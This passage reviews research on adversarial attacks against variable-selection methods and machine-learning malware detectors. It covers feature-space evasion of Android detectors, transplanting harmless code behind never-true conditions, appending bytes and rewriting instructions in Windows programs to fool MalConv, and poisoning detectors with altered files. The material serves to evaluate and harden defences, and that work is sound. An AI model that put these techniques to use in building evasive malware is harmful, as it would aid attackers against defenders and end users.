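Estimating rates of change amplifies measurement noise. If position readings have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and are $h$ seconds apart, the usual estimate of acceleration from three successive readings has an error of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/h^2$. Suppose a pendulum's angle $\theta$ obeys $\ddot\theta = -\sin\theta$ and never exceeds 0.2 radians. Over this range, $\sin\theta$ and $\theta$ differ by at most 0.0013. With angle errors of 0.0001 radians and a reading every 0.05 seconds, each acceleration estimate is off by roughly 0.1, about 70 times that difference. Unless there are very many readings, the regression may return $-\theta$ instead of $-\sin\theta$. The two equations predict small swings equally well, but at 2 radians $-\theta$ gives an acceleration of $-2$ and $-\sin\theta$ gives $-0.91$.

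Later versions of SINDy reduce this problem. Some integrate the data instead of differentiating them. Others, such as the ensemble version by Urban Fasel and colleagues (2022), fit many resampled datasets and record how often each term appears. These methods address measurement noise, but noise designed to favour a particular term may not average out in the same way.

### Stability selection and deliberate outliers

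Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, also counts how often a variable is selected across resampled datasets. The analyst draws many random subsamples, usually each containing half of the observations, and runs the LASSO or another selection method on each. The final model keeps the variables selected in more than a set share of the subsamples, such as 60%, or a fixed number of the most frequently selected ones. A gene that is selected only because of a few unusual patients will be left out in many of the subsamples.

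This limits the influence of any single subsample. With 100 subsamples, a completely corrupted one can change a variable's selection frequency by only one percentage point. If the LASSO selects a relevant gene in 80 subsamples and the threshold is 60%, an attacker has to corrupt more than 20 subsamples to remove it. However, one altered patient record appears in about half of the subsamples.

In *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, Werner (2021) tested how well the method withstands deliberately placed outliers. The simulated datasets had 50 to 200 observations and 25 to 500 variables, five of which were relevant. In a few randomly chosen observations, Werner set all five relevant variables to zero, which is five standard deviations below their mean. Variables were selected by boosting, which builds a linear model in many small steps, and stability selection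 kept the five variables it selected most often.

Altering two observations out of 50 or 100, or five out of 200, was enough to make a fully correct selection very rare. In the largest dataset, that meant changing 25 of 100,000 measurements. The scarcity of unaltered subsamples explains much of this result. About 24% of half-size subsamples contain no altered observations when two of 50 are altered, and 3% when five of 200 are.

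Werner therefore proposed a trimmed version that discards up to 95% of the subsamples, starting with those whose models fit worst, before counting. When four of 50 observations were altered and the noise was low, ordinary stability selection missed all five relevant variables about ten times as often as the trimmed version. The trimmed version usually did worse on clean data, and its advantage disappeared when too many observations were altered. Replacing boosting with a regression method designed to resist outliers helped at higher levels of corruption but also selected less accurately on clean data.

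These outliers come from an attacker who knows which variables matter but does not optimise the outliers against stability selection. Werner tested boosting and an outlier-resistant regression, not the LASSO. Werner suggests that Li and colleagues' attack, restricted to a small number of entries, would fit this setting, but did not run it.

There are reasons to expect such an attack to succeed. If an attacker shifts every observation slightly, as in the weather example, every subsample contains the same bias, and counting cannot remove it. Trimming relies on corrupted subsamples fitting badly, but swapping two nearly identical genes barely changes the fit. Werner also notes that no selection method can overcome an attacker who replaces all the outcomes with zeros, because this destroys all information about which variables matter. With 500 variables, the outcomes make up only 0.2% of the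 numbers in the dataset.

### Recent studies and worst-case analysis

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 attack variable selection. The closest recent attack study, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), concerns prediction error. Its main linear model is ridge regression, which does not select variables. The attacker adds records to the training data and balances the damage against the risk of detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that many slightly abnormal records can be safer for an attacker than a few extreme ones, particularly when the data come from many identical sensors with the same security flaw.

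Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attack still got past existing defences, including one that keeps only the records the model fits best, and some defences made the model worse than it was with no defence. Li and colleagues' budgets limit the size of the changes but do not measure how suspicious the altered records would look, so a similar study of the LASSO would be useful.

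Other recent experiments test defences. *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) simulates 12 data sources with 512 observations each, and one or two of the sources send corrupted information. The task is to find six relevant variables among 256 when some of the measurements are missing. In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a variable-selecting neural network on deliberately perturbed inputs. On coloured images of handwritten digits, its selections were 6.3% more reproducible at nearly the same sparsity. This improvement in stability does not show how the method would fare against someone trying to insert a particular variable.

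Accidental instability, such as that of the gene lists, shows that small differences in the data can change a conclusion, but not that anyone could steer the conclusion towards a chosen gene. Li and colleagues' experiments show that steering is possible with certain budgets and full access to the data. Worst-case analysis looks for the smallest change that would reverse a conclusion, whether or not anyone would ever make that change.

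*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to ordinary least squares. Earlier work had found published economic studies in which removing a few observations reversed the sign of an estimated effect. The paper proves that such sensitivity is exponentially unlikely if the data are well behaved, even when the linear model is wrong, so its occurrence is a reason to investigate the data. In one of the economic datasets, reversing the study's conclusion required removing over 50% more observations with the Huber loss than with squared error. These results concern the coefficients of a fixed set of variables. The LASSO can be more sensitive because removing an observation may also change which variables it selects.

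## Experiments on malware feature vectors

The simplest experiments on malware detectors use feature-space attacks, which change an app's feature vector without rebuilding the app. Researchers can therefore attack thousands of samples and count how many feature changes each evasion requires. The results depend on which edits the researchers allow and how well the attack searches among them.

### An early attack on a neural network

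In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks of various sizes on the DREBIN dataset, which contains 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, missed 9.7% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless apps.

The attacker in this study knows the network but cannot remove features and can add at most 20, all from the manifest. Each addition takes one extra line in that file and does not interfere with the app's code. Malicious apps in the dataset have 62 features on average, and a quarter of them have 83 or more, so an average one would not stand out after 20 additions.

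The attack adds one feature at a time. At each step, it computes how steeply the network's probability for "harmless" would rise with each absent manifest feature and sets the feature with the steepest rise to 1. It then recomputes the slopes, because each addition changes them. The attack stops when the network classifies the app as harmless, when it reaches the limit, or when no remaining addition would help.

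Against the network described above, the attack had a success rate of 63%, with an average of 14.5 additions. The success rate ranged from 35% to 84% across all the networks, and Grosse and colleagues found no clear relation between it and the number or size of the layers. The conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), adds that the attack used only 89 of about 234,000 manifest features. For two of the three networks examined in that version, the attack gave more than 80% of the malicious apps the same permission, which lets an app change the phone's audio settings.

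Grosse and colleagues found that detectors with fewer features were easier to fool, even though the attacker had fewer features to change. When they trained networks on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 99%. They explain that each feature has more influence on the result when there are fewer of them. Retraining on attacked apps had mixed effects. For one network, retraining with 100 such apps lowered the success rate from 73% to 67%, but using 250 raised it to 79%.

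### Why features need different methods from pixels

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. An attacker can make very small changes to an image, but an app either requests a permission or does not, and the effect of a full change can differ from what the gradient predicts. In the toy network with one malware and one benign channel, suppose the malware channel is at 0.2. Adding one string would contribute $-0.6$ to that channel, and adding another would contribute 0.3 to the benign channel, which is already active. The gradient predicts that the first string will lower the score more, but the malware channel cannot fall below zero, so the first string lowers the score by only 0.2, while the second lowers it by 0.3.

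A limit on the number of changed features, called an $\ell_0$ budget, causes a further difficulty because the average of two allowed changes may break the limit. With a budget of one change, an attacker may add feature A or feature B, but the average of these options changes both features by half. Many methods for other norms rely on such averages being allowed. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, a study of images, that most earlier techniques therefore do not carry over to $\ell_0$ budgets.

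Trying every combination is also infeasible, since an app that lacks $m$ features has $2^m$ possible versions under an add-only rule. A common compromise is to search over fractional values and then round them to 0 or 1. The rounding rule can determine whether the attack works. Suppose an app scores 1, the detector flags scores above zero, and the app lacks 100 features that each have a weight of $-0.05$. The change with the smallest Euclidean length that brings the score to zero sets each of these features to 0.2.

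- Deterministic rounding turns values below 0.5 into 0. It removes every change, so the attack fails.
- Randomised rounding sets each feature to 1 with a probability of 20%. The attack needs at least 20 additions and gets them about 54% of the time.
- Prioritised rounding, a newer method, sorts the features by the size of their fractional change, sets them to whole values one at a time, and checks the detector after each. It always succeeds here, after exactly 20 additions.

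*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used the first two kinds of rounding to attack a detector for Windows programs. The detector's input was a vector of 22,761 entries, one for each system function a program might call. The paper also tested two methods that avoid fractions. At each step, one adds every feature whose slope is at least the root mean square of all the slopes, and the other adds only the feature with the steepest slope. All four methods could add features but not remove them.

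They then used each attack for adversarial training and tested every resulting network against all the attacks, including the one by Grosse and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of malware that evaded detection, including malware that each network missed without any attack (8.1% for ordinary training).

| Attack used in training | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | All steep slopes | Steepest slope | Grosse and colleagues |
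|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomised rounding | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| All steep slopes | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| Steepest slope | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

The last row shows that testing against a single attack can be misleading. When tested with the attack used in its training, this network let through only 7.9% of the malware, slightly less than the ordinary network misses with no attack. Each of the two rounding attacks got 99.5% of the malware past it. Training with randomised rounding gave the most even protection, but it raised the false-positive rate from 8.2% to 11.8%.

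### The σ-binary attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) introduced prioritised rounding in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* and tested it on two attacks designed for continuous inputs. One of them, the Carlini-Wagner attack, succeeded against an undefended network 100% of the time with prioritised rounding and 49.45% of the time with the better of the two older rounding methods. An evaluator who used that older method would have concluded that the undefended network stops about half of these attacks.

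*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) had earlier found that the rounding scheme matters little. The two findings probably differ because they concern different attacks. The 2019 paper tested attacks that move every feature by a fixed amount at each step. With Al-Dujaili and colleagues' settings of 50 steps of 0.02, a feature that keeps moving in one direction ends at exactly 1 and needs no rounding. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the change needed to cross the decision boundary, and that change often consists of many small fractions.

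Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also designed a new attack, σ-binary, which looks for an evasion that changes as few features as possible. It minimises

$$L(x + \delta) + \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma$ is a small constant. $L$ is the network's output for "malicious" minus its output for "harmless", and it stops falling once the app is past the boundary by a set margin. The sum is a smooth substitute for counting the changed features. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.01 of a feature, a change of 0.1 as half a feature, and a full change as 0.99.

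After each step, the attack sets very small changes to zero. It also rounds the current solution by priority and keeps the result if it evades the detector with fewer changes than the best result so far. Once the search has settled, the attack varies the margin to explore both sides of the boundary, because the best fractional solution does not always round to the best whole-number one. If the defence includes a second model to detect tampered inputs, the attack adds a term for evading that model too.

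The test data came from Malscan, a collection of 11,583 malicious and 11,613 harmless apps from 2011 to 2018, with each app described by the 10,000 most frequent features. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked an undefended network and seven defended ones, with full knowledge of each defence. Four of the defences (KDE, DLA, DNN⁺ and ICNN) add a second model to detect tampered inputs. Two (AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA) use adversarial training, the first with a single attack and the second with a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA combines both approaches.

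| Defence | Success with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| KDE | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN⁺ | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

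Without adversarial training, a second model made almost no difference. Adversarial training helped by forcing the attacker to change more features. AT-MaxMA held up better against attacks limited to 50 changes, and PAD-SMA was slightly better when there was no limit. Both defences raised more false alarms. AT-MaxMA wrongly flagged 9.61% of harmless apps, and PAD-SMA 10.43% if every suspicious input counts as malicious, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network. Arp and colleagues had considered a rate of 1% tolerable.

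### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

PAD-SMA had looked much stronger in its designers' tests. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reported that PAD-SMA still detected at least 83.45% of the Malscan malware under each of 27 attacks, an attack success rate of at most 16.55%. The paper reported one exception, an attack that imitates several harmless apps in turn and keeps whichever version evades detection.

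Part of the difference comes from how thoroughly each study ran the same attacks. One of the 27 attacks was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly follows the gradient and then moves the result back into the permitted range. In the version that scales each step by its Euclidean length, Li and colleagues used 100 steps, and about 4% of the malware evaded detection. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used up to 10,000 steps, tuned the settings to each defence and applied prioritised rounding, and 79.90% evaded detection. They trained their own copy of PAD-SMA, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Their new attack raised the success rate to 94.56%.

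The choice of attack matters as much as the effort put into it. In tests by Li and colleagues, AT-rFGSM detected 99.16% of the malware under a rounding attack similar to the one used in its training, but only 6% under projected gradient descent with sparser steps.

The attacker's knowledge can matter even more. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran σ-binary without information about PAD-SMA's second model, the success rate was 3.32%. The second model caught nearly all the altered apps because the attack was not set up to evade it.

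A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because a better search might succeed under the same rules. A successful attack is much stronger evidence that the defence fails, since it produces specific vectors that anyone with the model can check.

### Spreading the weight over more features

Experiments on a linear detector can use the strongest attack, because making the permitted edits in order of weight, largest first, always gives the lowest possible score.

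Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, used this to design a linear detector that is harder to evade, SEC-SVM. It is the support vector machine from DREBIN with a cap on every weight:

$$\min_{w, b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + C \sum_{i} \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\text{lb}} \le w_s \le w^{\text{ub}} \text{ for every } s$$

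Here $f(x)$ is the sum of the app's weights plus a constant $b$, and $y_i$ is $+1$ for malware and $-1$ for harmless apps. The sum penalises apps that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets how much this penalty counts. Tight caps force the detector to spread its weight over many features instead of relying on a few strong ones. If an app scores 3 above the threshold, an attacker may need only two changes to evade detection when the largest weights are 2.5, but needs at least six when no weight exceeds 0.5.

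This reverses the result for regression, where protecting against small changes to every input led to a penalty on $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$ and so to sparse solutions. For an attacker who makes a few large changes, the matching penalty is on $\max_s |w_s|$, which favours weights of equal size. Demontis and colleagues conclude that security trades off against sparsity. A model that uses only a few features is easier to store and explain, but an attacker can evade it by changing only those.

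Demontis and colleagues trained both detectors on 30,000 apps from a collection of about 127,000, using 10,000 features, and tested them on the rest. They averaged the results over ten random splits. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary support vector machine and 0.5 in SEC-SVM. With the threshold set for 1% false positives and an attacker who knew the model exactly, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and SEC-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. They describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, though fifteen is only 7.5 times two. Without an attack, SEC-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary version.

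They also trained a version only on manifest features, because an attacker cannot safely remove them. This version detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

Spreading a classifier's weights evenly across features only raises the number of changes an attacker needs. Demontis and colleagues also simulated an attacker who does not know the model and makes malware resemble harmless apps, starting with the features whose frequencies differ most between the two. This attack needed more changes than one based on knowledge of the model, but after enough of them, malware and harmless apps had nearly the same feature vectors. No classifier that uses only these features can then reliably separate them, however it distributes its weights.

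### Vectors without a working program

An edited vector may not correspond to any working program, because features depend on one another in ways that the vector does not record. Li and colleagues give the example of hiding a call to a system function through reflection, in which a program looks up the function by name while it runs. This can remove the call from the vector, but it adds the functions that perform the lookup, and their detector uses some of those as features. It may therefore be impossible to remove the original call from the vector without changing anything else in it.

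Even adding features can be difficult. Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker can add a call in code that never runs, but a detector could ignore such code by analysing only the parts of the app that other parts call. If the added call must run, the attacker has to fit it into the existing code, and a mistake may cause Android to close the app. Removing features is harder still. The best attack on SEC-SVM mostly removes features, while the best attack on the ordinary version mostly adds them, so the fifteen changes may be harder to make than one would expect from their number alone.

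The best possible attack on feature vectors gives an upper bound on what a real attacker can achieve, provided the rules allow every change that attacker could make. It is an upper bound because every working program has a vector, but some vectors match no working program. For a linear detector, sorting the weights gives this bound exactly. For a neural network, the search may miss better attacks, so the measured success rate may fall short of the bound. Grosse and colleagues did not allow changes to an app's code, so an attacker who can make such changes might do better than theirs.

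Researchers still attack DREBIN vectors, as in *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025). A 2025 competition, described in *DeepTrust* (2025), had separate tracks for edited vectors and for attacks on the apps themselves.

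## Experiments on working malicious files

When researchers alter a real program instead of its feature vector, the program must still do what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so researchers either restrict themselves to edits that should leave behaviour unchanged by design, or run the altered file and compare it with the original. Li and colleagues say that malware research commonly assumes an "oracle" that can determine whether two files do the same thing. In practice, human analysts or automated test environments make this judgement.

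A program's feature vector may match many files or none, so an attacker can't just compute an adversarial vector and convert it back into a file. That conversion is easy for an image, whose vector is its pixel values. For a program, the attacker has to edit the file, extract its features again and check the new score.

### Four constraints

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, argue that anyone who designs such an attack should state four constraints:

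- **Available transformations:** the edits the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but never removing it.
- **Preserved behaviour:** what the program must still do, and the tests that check it.
- **Plausibility:** the altered file must look like a real program to a person who inspects it.
- **Resistance to preprocessing:** a defender's clean-up tools, such as those that delete code that can never run, must not undo the changes.

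Many earlier attacks met only some of these requirements. Grosse and colleagues added manifest lines that leave an app working, but a defender could strip out permissions that the app never uses. In a 2016 attack on PDF detectors, the altered files still produced their malicious network traffic in a test environment. However, the attack relied partly on whether a file contained fonts, which a defender could easily stop using as evidence. A 2017 attack that moved code within Android apps broke most of the apps it changed.

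An attack that modifies a file can do no better than the best attack on the file's feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that it can do equally well if the attacker can set each feature to any permitted value without changing the others. This condition roughly holds for the pixels of an image, but rarely for the features of a program.

### Side-effect features

A function call needs valid parameters, and the code that prepares them may need further functions, permissions or libraries, all of which can appear in the feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additional changes side-effect features. If $x$ is the original vector, $\delta$ the intended change and $\eta$ the side effects, the altered file's vector is $x + \delta + \eta$.

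Suppose a malicious app scores 0.5 above the threshold of a DREBIN-style detector, and the attacker can add one of two pieces of code from harmless apps:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the string the attacker wants | $-0.60$ | $-0.40$ |
| Weights of the strings that come with it | $+0.30$ and $+0.25$ | $-0.20$ and $+0.05$ |
| Total change in the score | $-0.05$ | $-0.55$ |

Someone who edited only the vector would choose the string in code A. In the real app, adding code A barely changes the score, while adding code B gets the app past the detector. The side effects also depend on what the app already contains. If the malicious app has the string worth $+0.30$ to begin with, adding code A lowers its score by 0.35 instead of 0.05.

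### Moving code from harmless apps into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an Android attack to address this problem. Their data were 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They trained DREBIN's support vector machine and SEC-SVM, the version with capped weights, on a random two thirds of the apps. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the remaining third, the DREBIN detector caught 5,330 and SEC-SVM caught 4,108.

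The attacker knows each detector completely. Before attacking, they take the 500 strings with the most negative weights and collect up to five examples of code for each from harmless apps. They use program analysis to extract the code that produces the string, along with everything that code needs to be valid. They then insert each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discard pieces that would raise the score overall.

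For each malicious app, the attack selects the pieces of code that would lower the app's score the most, until the predicted score falls below the threshold, and then inserts them together. The inserted code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and should leave the app's behaviour unchanged. The researchers made the condition hard for static analysis to resolve, so that clean-up tools would not recognise the code as dead. They also allowed each piece to add at most one permission, and never one that Android classes as dangerous.

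Every app that the software managed to rebuild evaded the detector, which Pierazzi and colleagues report as a success rate of 100%. That figure excludes apps for which the program-analysis tool failed. Counting those as failed attacks gives lower rates:

| Attacker's aim | Ordinary detector | SEC-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Just cross the threshold | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Reach a score typical of harmless apps | 85% | 73.3% |

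The failures came from bugs in a research tool, so better software might bring the rates closer to 100%. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000.

The researchers installed the altered apps on an emulator and started them. This would reveal an app that crashes on opening, but not one that fails later, and they describe it as only a smoke test. The design of the alterations is stronger evidence that the apps still worked, because the added code never runs and so cannot interfere with the rest of the app.

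Pierazzi and colleagues also conclude that counting changed features overestimates how much protection SEC-SVM provides. In feature space, fifteen changes had reduced its detection rate to 60%. The transplantation attack, which cannot remove anything, needed more than 50 on average. But one piece of code can bring in many strings at once, so adding the extra features takes the attacker little effort. The altered apps' general statistics mostly stayed within the normal range for harmless apps, whichever detector the attack targeted.

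### Unused space in Windows programs

Windows program files have room for content that has no effect when the program runs. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes several places for such content, including a header kept for compatibility with an older operating system, gaps between sections, and the end of the file. A detector that reads raw bytes treats these areas like any others unless its designers exclude them.

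MalConv is especially vulnerable to added bytes because it keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file that occurs. Suppose one filter responds to byte patterns common in harmless programs, and its strongest response to a malicious file is 0.2. If bytes added at the end produce a response of 0.9, the network uses 0.9 instead. The malicious code is still in the file, but the classification now also depends on added bytes that do nothing when the program runs.

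The attacker still has to choose the bytes. A gradient with respect to a byte's value would be meaningless, because byte values have no useful order (65 is not a slightly weaker version of 66). But the network first maps each value to a learned vector, and the attacker can compute which way to move that vector to make the file look harmless. The attacker then looks for a real byte value whose vector lies in roughly that direction.

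*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) used this approach to add a small number of bytes to the end of malicious files, and up to 60% of the modified files evaded MalConv. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019) tested a later version of the attack, by Felix Kreuk and colleagues, with additions of up to 5% of the file size. The attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against each of three raw-byte detectors. Lucas and colleagues also found it comparatively easy to stop by zeroing the bytes in sections without instructions before classifying the file.

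### Searching with only the detector's answers

An attacker without the model's parameters can submit altered versions of a file and keep the changes that lower its score. GAMMA, a method introduced in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), searches among blocks of content taken from harmless programs. It minimises

$$f(x \oplus s) + \lambda\, C(s)$$

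where $x$ is the malicious file and $s$ lists how much of each block to add. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for making those additions, $f$ is the detector's score, and $C(s)$ is the amount of added content. A limit on the number of queries stops the search.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily added file size is penalized. If $C(s)$ counts bytes and $\lambda$ is $10^{-5}$, adding 10,000 bytes is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than 0.1. At $10^{-7}$, the same reduction would offset a million added bytes. GAMMA uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a group of candidates, combines and varies the best ones, and repeats. Ponte and colleagues used groups of ten and allowed 500 queries, enough for about 50 rounds.

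Using content from harmless programs makes this search easier. *secml-malware* (2021), which presents a library of such attacks, compared attackers who knew the model with attackers who could only query it 500 times. Most attacks worked less well with queries alone, because the attacker had to estimate which changes would help. The exception was the version of GAMMA that adds such content to the end of the file, which reduced the detection rate to about 10%.

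Both comparisons depend on the detector returning a score. A detector that returns only "malicious" or "harmless" does not show whether a change has helped until the file crosses the threshold, so the search has much less information to guide it.

Other methods choose from a set of edits that keep the file format valid. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) cites an early experiment in which randomly chosen edits evaded a learned detector 13% of the time. *MAB-Malware* (2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated attempts which edits tend to work. Once a file evades detection, a second component removes any unnecessary edits.

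Success rates vary a good deal between malware families. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026), the MAB-Malware attack targeted a detector trained on EMBER features and produced evasive versions of 2,058 of 2,216 files from one family (93%), 1,010 of 1,026 from another (98%) and 1,595 of 2,191 from a third (73%). The researchers chose these families because the attack worked well on them, so the average over all malware could be lower.

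### Rewriting the instructions themselves

Blanking out unused space does not help against an attack that changes the working code. Lucas and colleagues adapted two methods from security research that protect programs by making each copy slightly different. One rewrites code in place, for example by replacing an instruction with an equivalent one or reordering instructions that do not depend on each other. The other moves code to a new part of the file and fills the space left behind with instructions that have no lasting effect.

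The attack goes through the program one function at a time and proposes a random rewrite of each. An attacker who knows the network computes the direction $g$ in which the function's learned vectors should move to make the file look harmless, and the change $d$ that the rewrite would cause in them. The attacker keeps the rewrite if $g \cdot d > 0$. An attacker who doesn't know the network submits the altered file to it and keeps the rewrite if the "harmless" probability rises.

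Lucas and colleagues attacked three detectors. They trained two of them, the raw-byte networks MalConv and AvastNet, on data from a collection of 278,316 Windows programs. The third was a public network trained by Anderson and Roth. They tested the attack on 100 malicious files per detector, all smaller than 512 KB and not compressed or encrypted. The detectors had detected the original files with high confidence, which makes the test harder for the attacker.

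Because the rewrites are random, the researchers repeated each attack. They report the share of files that got through at least once, as well as the share of all attempts that succeeded. The difference matters to an attacker who has only one chance. These were the results when the attacker saw only the detector's probabilities, could move code but not rewrite it in place, and could enlarge the file by 5%:

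| Detector | Files that evaded at least once in three attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95% | 92% |
| AvastNet | 92% | 87% |
| Anderson and Roth's network | 59% | 56% |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the network and ten attempts per file, moving code got at least 92% of files past each detector, even if the file could grow by only 1%. Rewriting code in place worked on at most 52%. Without guidance, random rewriting almost always failed, with no more than four files in 100 evading any detector after 200 random versions of each file. Most of the effect therefore comes from the guidance, rather than from detectors simply failing on unfamiliar code.

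### What the 2026 dataset contains

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five attack programs to produce 77,943 altered Windows files. One part of the dataset has 44,347 files sorted by malware family, and the other has 33,596 sorted by type, such as spyware. The paper reports evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% against a detector trained on EMBER features.

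These rates follow the usual definition, which counts only files that the detector caught before the attack. In the family collection, it had caught 18,750 of 44,607 original files, about 42%, and 18,441 of those evaded it after alteration. In the type collection, 23,239 of the 25,204 files it had caught evaded it after alteration. The combined success rate is 94.8%.

The detector misses 72,450 of the 77,943 files and flags the other 5,493. It had already missed the originals of 30,770 of the files it misses, so it would be wrong to describe all 77,943 as evasive. In the family collection, 3,001 files that had passed as harmless became detectable after alteration, nearly all because of Pesidious, an attack program that had targeted a different detector.

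The high success rate also comes from choosing the best of several attempts. Košťál and Jureček ran the five programs in six configurations, three of which targeted the EMBER detector directly. For each original file, they kept one altered version, preferring versions that had a low EMBER score and had grown little. The reported rates are therefore for all the programs combined.

Košťál and Jureček did not test whether any of the altered programs still worked, which they say was beyond the scope of their work. They relied on the attack programs to make only edits designed to preserve behaviour, but acknowledge that bugs can still produce faulty files.

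Košťál and Jureček found some such bugs themselves in Pesidious, which produced 47.5% of the final family collection. It returned the same output for different inputs 332 times in the family collection and 2,143 times in the type collection. In 502 other cases it returned the input unchanged. They replaced these outputs, but had noticed them only because the files were identical to each other or to the originals. This comparison would not reveal a program that crashes when it starts.

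The paper shows that the 77,943 files mislead one detector from 2018, but not that all of them work as malware. This matters less for some uses, since a defender may want to block a malicious file even if it no longer runs properly, as *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* points out. But anyone estimating the threat from working malware would first have to run the files.

Košťál and Jureček also used the files to poison new detectors. They trained a detector on the family data, and 26.1% of the altered files evaded it. When they replaced 0.5% of the training data with altered files labelled harmless, 92.8% evaded it. The detector's F1 on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the problem. Adding altered files with correct labels made evasion less common.

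This setup favours the attacker, because the poisoned files and the test files came from the same attack programs. The family data also contain many similar files. When Košťál and Jureček tested the unpoisoned family detector on the type collection, it caught only 27.5% of the malware.

### Behaviour, queries and other detectors

The table compares the main studies on the three points that determine how far their results apply outside the laboratory. VirusTotal's scanners serve as a rough test of whether success carries over. The VirusTotal figures for GAMMA come from GAMMA's developers, as cited by Košťál and Jureček.

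| Attack | Tests of behaviour | Queries per file | Effect on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code transplantation | Apps started on an emulator | None; the attacker knows the model | Not reported |
| GAMMA | None; relies on the design of the edits | Up to 500 in later tests | Average detections fell from 46.6 to 34.5 |
| Instruction rewriting | Ten harmless programs, a stress-testing tool and ten malicious programs | One for every attempted rewrite; total not reported | Median detections fell from 55 to 33–36 |
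| 2026 dataset | None | Not reported | Weak against EMBER2024 and leading products |

Lucas and colleagues tested behaviour most directly. They used the altered harmless programs by hand, ran the stress-testing tool's own checks, and ran ten altered malicious programs in a controlled environment. All ten tried to reach the same network addresses, files and system functions as the originals. This is good evidence that the method can work, but ten is a small sample for estimating how often it fails. If one altered file in five were broken, all ten would still work about 11% of the time.

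The number of queries is harder to compare because Lucas and colleagues measure their black-box attack by running time, which was about 30 times that of the version with full knowledge. The attack needs a new probability after each attempted rewrite. If it tries one rewrite per function in each round, a program with 100 functions could require 20,000 queries over the full 200 rounds. The typical number may be far lower, because most successful attacks that moved code needed only one round when the attacker knew the network.

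Queries also take longer when a detector has several layers. Ponte and colleagues built a research system that first checks signatures, then applies a static model, and finally emulates the program to observe its behaviour. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds, so attacking one file with 500 queries would take more than an hour if every query reached that stage. The researchers therefore attacked the early layers and then submitted the resulting files to the whole system.

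The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker could avoid triggering them. An end-to-end attack, given enough time, would do at least as well as these transferred attacks, so the results may make the system look safer than it is.

Attacks that succeed against one model often do poorly against others. Košťál and Jureček cite results for AMG, another of the five programs, which evaded the EMBER detector 53.84% of the time but MalConv only 11.41% of the time. Against commercial antivirus products, its average evasion rate was 2.31%. A version that chose its edits at random evaded the same products 11.65% of the time, so what AMG had learned about its target did not help against them and may have made it less effective.

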